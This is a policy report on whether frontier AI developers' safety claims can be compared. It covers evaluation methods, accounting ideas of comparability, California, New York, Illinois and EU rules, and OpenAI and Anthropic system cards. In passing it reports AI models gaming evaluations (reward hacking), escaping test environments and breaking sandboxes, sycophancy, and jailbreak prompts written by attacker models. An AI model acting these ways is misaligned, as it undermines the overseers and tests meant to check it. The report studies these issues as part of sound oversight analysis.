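# Whether AI safety claims can be compared across developers, and what outside verification adds

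## What makes two safety claims comparable

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish some of the results. In November 2026, much of this testing still took place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A self-attestation is a developer's statement about its own safety, published without an outside check. California now requires the largest developers to publish some self-attestations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

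When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of cases on an internal benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for how safely a model uses a computer, down from 18.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. These figures compare two OpenAI models on OpenAI's own test. Anthropic, another developer, wrote in a research post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is an evaluation, or test; Ryan quotes the post in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. If a second developer announced 5% on a test of its own, readers couldn't tell from the two numbers which model was safer, because the second developer may have set harder tasks, taken a stricter view of what counts as misaligned, or left out its worst results.

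Two models' safety claims are comparable if a reader can attribute a difference between the claims to the models and not to the methods or the reporting. The reader needs comparable claims to rank the models.

### The basic terms

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the exact definition varies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any system no more than a year behind the state of the art as frontier. California's September 2025 law, SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Its narrower class of "large frontier developers" is also defined by revenue (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

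A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Google's documentation for its Gemini models serves this purpose and assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately. A safety framework is a more general written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, implement and publish such a framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a framework requires extra safeguards. For example, a developer might set one at the point where a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

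Whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold depends partly on how hard the testers tried to draw out what it can do. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts they use to do this. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed by the tenth, so a developer that allows ten attempts will tend to report a higher success rate than one that allows only one. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during a test. One harness might let a model run its code and read the error messages before trying again, while another might require an answer without that feedback.

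### More pages, more checking, and the same yardstick

Disclosure volume is how much a developer publishes, whether or not anyone has checked it. Verification strength is how far someone independent of the developer has confirmed a claim, and with what access. Either can be high when the other is low. A developer may publish a 200-page system card that no outsider has examined, while an auditor may spend months working with internal records to confirm a single sentence.

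Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace verification. Developers have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest, and public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or company. This distinction matters for comparison because an auditor who only verifies takes the developer's choice of test as given.

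Two developers can each publish 200 pages about different tests, and two auditors can confirm every figure, but a reader can still lack a common standard for comparing the results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 102,000 public results on 5,816 models. It separately assesses whether an outsider could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different setups and reporters agree. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed for a rerun was missing. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%.

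The survey covers AI benchmarks in general, not just safety tests. The 181 cases are the few that had more than one reporter, and the 5% cut-off doesn't account for chance. That last figure therefore doesn't show that half of all safety scores are off by 5%. But reporters quite often give different numbers for the same model on what is nominally the same measurement, and a reader who had only one reporter's number wouldn't know.

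Some of the differences arise before anyone runs a test. In an opinion piece, Martino Lena points to decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers make these decisions by their own criteria, and no rule requires them to disclose that they made them.

### What accountants mean by comparable

Financial reporting ran into this problem long before AI did. Investors choose between companies, each company prepares its own accounts, and the rules leave some room for choice. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules for much of the world, deals with it in the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018). Comparability there is the quality that lets users "identify and understand similarities in, and differences among, items". It is a property of at least two items,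 never of one. (Accounting researchers also measure it statistically, by how similarly two companies' accounts respond to the same economic events.)

The IFRS Foundation text distinguishes comparability from consistency and uniformity, which people easily mistake for it. Consistency means using the same methods for the same items, and it helps achieve the goal of comparability. Comparable information shows similar items as similar and dissimilar items as dissimilar, so uniformity can make a comparison worse by forcing unlike things into the same form.

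IASB's *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper that does not represent the Board's view, illustrates this with airlines. Two airlines may each list "aircraft" in their accounts. But if one carries freight and the other passengers, or one flies long routes and the other short ones, their aircraft wear out at different rates and cost different amounts to run. The shared label makes the aircraft seem alike, and the reader can't check whether they are. Readers comparing two system cards could face the same problem if both include the phrase "passed our cybersecurity evaluation".

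Verifiability is a separate quality in the Framework. A figure is verifiable if different knowledgeable and independent observers could agree that it faithfully represents what it claims to represent. In one of the Framework's examples, a checker verifies the value of a company's inventory by recalculating it from the quantities and costs with the company's own method, such as assuming that the oldest goods are sold first. If a competitor values identical goods at average cost, a checker can verify both figures even though they differ. The Framework accepts that more than one method can be faithful, but states that allowing alternative methods for the same phenomenon reduces comparability.

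### Four parts of a reported result

A simple model helps to keep the sources of difference apart. It is an aid to thinking, not an empirical finding:

reported result = true value + effect of method + reporting bias + chance

The difference between two developers' results includes differences in all four parts. It reflects the systems alone only if the last three parts are about equal for both developers, though they need not be zero. If both scores are 8 points too low, for example, the ranking is still right. Judging whether one model has crossed a threshold is harder, because an 8-point error matters there even if every other developer makes the same one.

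The true value is how often the model does the thing in question under the conditions the reader cares about, and the definition has to include those conditions. If one developer calls a model safe if it refuses harmful requests and another calls a model safe if it never acts outside its instructions, their results measure different things, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless.

The evaluation method can have a large effect on measured safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations in the main experiment. In a smaller experiment with five models, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of otherwise identical questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras scored the multiple-choice version by extracting the chosen answer and the open-ended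 version with an AI judge, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the wording. This matters little when comparing published claims, because developers' whole procedures differ too.

Gringras also tested a harness (Gringras calls them scaffolds) that splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. On the same test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this harness lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The same change of method therefore moved the gap between the two models by 35.6 points. In the four-part model, this means that the effect of method depends on the pairing of method and system. The accountants' warning about uniformity applies here too, because requiring everyone to use the same harness does not guarantee that it affects every system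 equally. The finding comes from one researcher's tests of models from February 2026. Gringras, who used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, calls for an independent team to repeat the work.

Reporting bias can arise when a developer chooses what to publish. A company that runs five versions of a test and publishes only the most flattering result has not lied about that result. Under the Conceptual Framework, however, the report would not be neutral, because neutrality rules out bias in selecting information as well as in presenting it.

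Chance can make two models' scores differ even when developers run and report their tests perfectly. If two models each have a true success rate of 30% on a task and each makes 100 independent attempts, their scores will be within about 13 percentage points of each other in 19 comparisons out of 20. With 1,000 attempts each, that range shrinks to about 4 points. Readers can't calculate how much of a gap could be due to chance unless a claim includes the number of attempts or a margin of error.

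The possible remedies address different parts of the sum. Disclosure reveals the method but does not correct the score. A reader who learns that one developer used a weak harness knows that its score is too low, but not by how much. According to the Framework, disclosures only "may partially compensate for non-comparability". A common standard equalises the method, as far as Gringras's result allows. An audit limits the bias. In a common outside test, one independent body runs the same test on several developers' models. This can equalise the method, remove the developers' control over reporting and, with enough repeated runs, measure chance variation. The testing start-up Gray Swan does something similar for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across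 developers' models.

### Why a verified claim may still not be comparable

An invented example shows what happens when a remedy fixes one source of error but not another. Developers A and B each have a model whose true success rate on a dangerous task is 30%. A tests its model in a poor harness, which lowers the score by 8 points, and publishes 22%. B uses a good harness but reports selectively, which lowers its score by 5 points, and publishes 25%. The example has no random variation, and the common harness in the table brings out each model's full ability.

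| Situation | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 30% | None |
| Claims as published | 22% | 25% | 3 points, A looks safer |
| Audit corrects B's selective reporting | 22% | 30% | 8 points, A looks safer |
| Common harness, no audit | 30% | 25% | 5 points, B looks safer |
| Common harness and audit | 30% | 30% | None |

The audit corrected B's figure but widened the gap between the claims from 3 points to 8, when the real gap is zero. The two errors had partly cancelled out in the published figures, and the audit removed only one of them. Using a common harness without an audit is no better, because it reverses the ranking.

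Whether a good auditor would also have caught A's poor harness depends on what the auditor checks the claim against. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) sets out the international standard that accountants use to check things other than past financial results, and it provides for two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion in what ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* calls positive form. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a conclusion in negative form, reporting only whether anything came to light to suggest a material misstatement.

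Both kinds of conclusion define a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and the proper measurement under the criteria chosen for the engagement. Omissions count, so B's selective reporting is a misstatement. If the criteria are A's own test procedure, A's 22% is not a misstatement, because that procedure does give 22%. Moving from limited to reasonable assurance would make a reader surer of the 22% without bringing it closer to 30%. The lower end of the AI Assurance Levels, Brundage and colleagues' scale for AI audits, has a similar pattern. An audit at the first level cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation, and one at the second can catch cherry-picked results.

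ISAE 3000 also distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the practitioner checks measurements made by the company or someone else, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. A direct engagement lets the auditor replace A's harness with a better one, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own metrics. But if A's auditor and B's auditor use that freedom differently, the reader again has two verified numbers from two different tests.

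## What the rules make developers disclose, and who checks it

No law described here tells every developer which test to run, though such a law could stop auditors from choosing different tests. The US state laws mostly require developers to publish more and report more to officials. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the European Union gives its regulator the power to check developers itself.

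The verbs in a law help show what it does. Anyone can read what a developer must "publish", but what it must "transmit" or "report" usually goes only to officials. Whoever must "review", "audit" or "evaluate" does the checking. The words after "comply with" give the standard, and a section near the end gives the penalty. The state laws are short enough to read this way. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text of SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

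The state-law duties in the table are those that apply to large frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois all use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Regime and dates | What developers publish | What only officials see | Who checks | Against what | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | No outside checker required; Attorney General can sue | The statute and the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
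| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | New state office reviews incident reports; Attorney General can sue | As in California, plus any rules the office writes | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
| Illinois SB 315, signed 6 July 2026, audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in California | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General can sue | The statute and the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |
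| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Summary of training content; some further summaries under the Code | Technical documentation; serious incidents; model reports under the Code | The European Commission's AI Office; often outside evaluators under the Code | The Act, the Code and the developer's own risk tiers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
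| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | Nothing new | Nothing new | A registered auditor, if the developer hires one | State law | SB 53's penalty still applies |
| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | An external auditor, by promise | The company's internal controls | None |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced 23 July 2026 | Reports on models | Incident reports | An independent organisation | Whether safety protocols keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Not law |

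### The template that three states share

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, after California and New York. All three laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

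The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with the same information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why.

The laws define the harm developers must look for. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

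Every large developer therefore reports under the same ten headings and uses the same definition of catastrophe, but each sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests. None of the three laws specifically requires developers to report the test harness, the number of attempts or the margin of error. California's legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law's requirements standardise the topics and not the measurements. Illinois goes slightly further by requiring machine-readable summaries, which would make it quicker to compile several developers' figures.

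California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California.

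The ban on false statements covers only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer follows its framework, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developer A in the earlier example could publish its 22% without breaking the law if it believed, reasonably and in good faith, that its weak harness was adequate.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The state laws also forbid smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their civil-penalty clauses name only large developers.

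### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the veto led to an expert working group, whose report shaped the new law. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on "trust but verify" and warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes that warning in arguing against copying SB 53 nationally. The experts were thinking of the tobacco industry, whose companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

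Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. Policymakers face what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but delay could expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers have much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management and makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies verify their claims, and later laws can draw on what everyone has learned. The same reasoning counts against prescribing a common test early, because the state might pick a bad one and be stuck with it.

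Singer and colleagues write that this approach empowers government bodies to verify industry claims, but the text of SB 53 develops the trust part of the approach much more than the verification part. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Attorney General can sue. Employees who assess these risks can report their employer to the Attorney General, and the employer may not retaliate. But the Act gives neither office the power to inspect a developer's records, order an audit or test a model. Developers must keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years, but no clause requires them to hand those versions over.

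Incident reporting also has a gap. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under SB 53, such an event is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or the model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

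Singer and colleagues accept that the work is unfinished. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They know the law well, since one member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

### Illinois sends in an auditor

SB 1047 included a third-party audit requirement. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, left the requirement out of SB 53 but predicted that it could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois enacted an audit requirement first. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

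A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

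The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Because that section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the audit can show whether a company did so, but not whether its thresholds match a competitor's. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any.

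Under the version of the bill that the legislature sent to the governor, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Attorney General get a redacted copy of the audit report, although National Law Review says that they get the full report. Any access they request to the report is also subject to redaction. The developer therefore decides, within the permitted grounds, what to redact before any official reads the auditor's findings. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters may have expected the state to receive some, but no clause requires developers to send them.

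Sources differ on when the law's requirements start. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that audits start a year later. National Law Review dates transparency reports and incident reporting to 2028 too. The law's text sets 2028 for the framework and the audit, and gives no separate date for transparency reports or incident reporting.

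### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws from September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, while SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, which carries a government credential. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but they have an incentive to do so because an audit may reduce their legal liability for harm.

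From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. They may not audit their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, and each report must give the audit's scope, objectives, results and supporting documentation. If developers start hiring auditors, readers will at least be able to see what each audit set out to examine.

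SB 813's standards don't exist yet. The law asks a state agency to convene working groups to write them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. On 18 September, nine days after signing both laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

### The EU's regulator sees more than the public

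The EU AI Act relies less on publication. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but they only have to share their technical documentation when requested by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher, so the EU rules can cover models that the state laws miss.

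Providers can voluntarily use the Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In many cases they must also use independent external evaluators. An American reader may therefore find more in a published system card than European law requires, while the AI Office holds more detailed information that the reader can't see.

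Penalties for false information are higher in Europe than under the three American frontier laws. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluations, and none of the American laws gives a state agency comparable powers.

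### A promise and a bill in Washington

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The government's own contribution so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No regulator can fine a company for breaking it.

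The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set a binding, uniform national standard that includes model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the auditor would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

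An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have to judge whether the framework was good enough. That judgment would be more useful to anyone worried about catastrophe, but much harder to make, because auditors may disagree about what is acceptable. OpenAI supports this part of the bill but has not endorsed all of it.

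### Powers on paper and powers in use

Most of the checking in the table was not yet legally in force in 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois first requires audits in 2028, and California's register becomes compulsory in 2029 unless the governor's order brings it forward. No developer could therefore have undergone a compulsory audit under any of these laws by the end of 2026.

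About a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblowers. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they won't show which developer had which problem. A fine would be easier to spot, because the Attorney General can only collect one by suing, and the lawsuit would appear in court records. In the EU, the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

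### The nearest thing to a common measure

The EU AI Act comes closest to making safety claims comparable across developers. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name a protocol. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but signatories define their own risk tiers and explain why they consider a given level acceptable.

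*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could perhaps require developers to describe their test conditions in a common form without a new statute. California's agencies have less freedom. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General rewrite the law's key definitions, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

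### Audits before standards

Industry objects that the states are imposing rules before there are standards to measure compliance against. Kiowa County Press quotes a critic of the bill that became SB 53, who called it "untethered to measurable standards" and its reporting duties vague. The objection is stronger against compulsory audits, because auditors need a standard to audit against and the United States has no binding national one. Even the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for audits, says the only generally recognised framework is one the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. That framework is voluntary, and the institute is revising it.

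The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle, but says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The same difficulty applies to developers' own tests.

The sponsors reply that waiting is worse. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen said in a statement from Illinois Senate Democrats that she wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework". Wiener calls it absurd for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. Illinois has also left some time to build up the expertise, roughly a year and a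 half between the bill's passage and the first audits by MultiState's count.

Illinois can audit developers without a national standard because each developer sets its own standard, and such an audit may well catch a company that ignores its promises. The critics are right that these audits won't produce results that a reader can rank. A delay wouldn't solve that problem unless someone used the time to write a national standard.

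There is no agreement on who should set the standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants both mandatory national requirements and industry standards that leading developers work on together. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These were proposals, and SB 53 still lets each developer set its own thresholds.

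## Lining up two developers' published claims

Until common standards exist, a reader who wants to rank two models has to work from what the developers publish. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, each with a long system card. Both companies' safety frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could produce dangerous abilities before the safeguards against them are ready.

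*November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026) lists successors that both companies released in November. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same cybersecurity rating as Astra, so translating between the companies' labels is still a problem.

### What each developer claimed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The safety overview at the front of the card gives no level for biology, chemistry or AI self-improvement.

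The summary at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers all three dangers. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to "novel" ones. On cyberattacks, Anthropic sees "no indication" that the model "can develop novel offensive capabilities". On AI research, Anthropic's internal measures don't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

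Anthropic had outside help with the last claim. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, using five tasks and 10 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR says its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR (2026) tested Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

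The table lists what a reader needs to know to compare the claims. "Not given" means the item is missing from the opening summaries and the outside accounts used here, though the body of a system card may include it.

| Item | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability named | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: help with making weapons | Astra: finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Opus 5.5: novel offensive capabilities | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: replacing researchers, speeding up development |
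| Wording of the threshold | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: "non-novel" (CB-1) or "novel" (CB-2) weapons | Astra: "many well-protected systems" (Critical). Opus 5.5: not given | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: sustained 2× acceleration |
| Result | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: CB-1, not CB-2 | Astra: Critical. Opus 5.5: no indication | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: 2× not shown |
| Version tested | No detail beyond the model's name | No detail beyond the model's name | No detail beyond the model's name |
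| Safeguards in the test | Astra: production safeguards off in refusal tests. Opus 5.5: not given | Astra: production safeguards off in refusal tests. Opus 5.5: off in a test on known flaws | Not given |
| Elicitation | Not given | Astra: "the right tools and access". Opus 5.5: not given | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: METR had 10 business days |
| Number of runs | Not given | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: 1,829 known flaws, attempts per flaw not given | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: five METR tasks, runs not given |
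| Human baseline | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: graders' estimate of 8.4 working days | Not given | Not given |
| Who ran the test | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: Anthropic | Astra: OpenAI, plus expert assessments. Opus 5.5: Anthropic | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: Anthropic and METR |
| What was withheld | Not given | Not given | Astra: not given. Opus 5.5: not given, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary |

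### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's two labels apply only to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's equivalents are in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

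High therefore looks like CB-1, and Critical looks like CB-2. But OpenAI's definitions depend on who is using the model, while Anthropic's summary refers only to the weapon. A model that could help an expert reproduce a known weapon, but couldn't help a novice, would fall short of High yet might still count as CB-1. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, regulated agent on its own, it would be Critical under OpenAI's definitions but CB-1 under Anthropic's summary, because the weapon isn't novel.

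A developer can also change its definitions. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A reader comparing "not CB-2" across two Anthropic models needs to check which version of the threshold applied to each.

Anthropic withheld the CB-2 label from Opus 5.5 because the model differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Those weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a related figure from the card for the later Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the expert teams' submissions without that model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. This is a rough human baseline, but it is a guess, and a control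 group doing the same work without AI would be better evidence. thezvi agrees with the decision not to apply CB-2 to Mythos 5.2, but wants to know what higher number would have led Anthropic to apply it.

OpenAI's card does include a test involving biology. Attacker models wrote prompts designed to trick earlier GPT models into giving harmful help with biology, violence or cyberattacks, and OpenAI measured how often Astra refused them. This tests Astra's willingness to help. Even a model that refused every prompt could be capable of giving a great deal of help if someone got around its refusals, so a refusal rate can't be compared with CB-1.

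### New exploits and novel capabilities

OpenAI's description of Critical cyber capability is fairly specific. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about and devise new exploits for them. It can do this against "many well-protected systems", with no human directing each stage. Anthropic's phrase, "novel offensive capabilities", doesn't specify the targets, how many there are, or how much a person helps.

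"New" and "novel" may not mean the same thing either. OpenAI means new ways to exploit particular flaws. Anthropic could mean a kind of attack that nobody has carried out before, which would be a much stricter standard. It probably doesn't mean finding unknown flaws, because its models already seem to do that. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says his team has spent the year using successive Claude models to harden Firefox, with each round leaving fewer bugs to find. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Opus 5.5 could therefore be finding and exploiting unknown flaws without contradicting Anthropic's statement.

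The companies also express different degrees of certainty. OpenAI said in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By September it said that Astra met the threshold. Anthropic's "no indication" resembles the August wording because it leaves open whether harder testing would find something. Its decision to "treat" Opus 5.5 as CB-1 also leaves the question open, because a developer can take that precaution without proving that the model has the capability.

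The published scores don't show how the two developers' models compare. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. Its score depends heavily on the test, and a score of 100% doesn't show how far its ability extends beyond what the test measures. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. If the cases are independent, chance would move that figure by only about 2 points either way. But finding a flaw that someone has already published is a different task from exploiting one, so the difference between 81.3% and 42.4% isn't meaningful.

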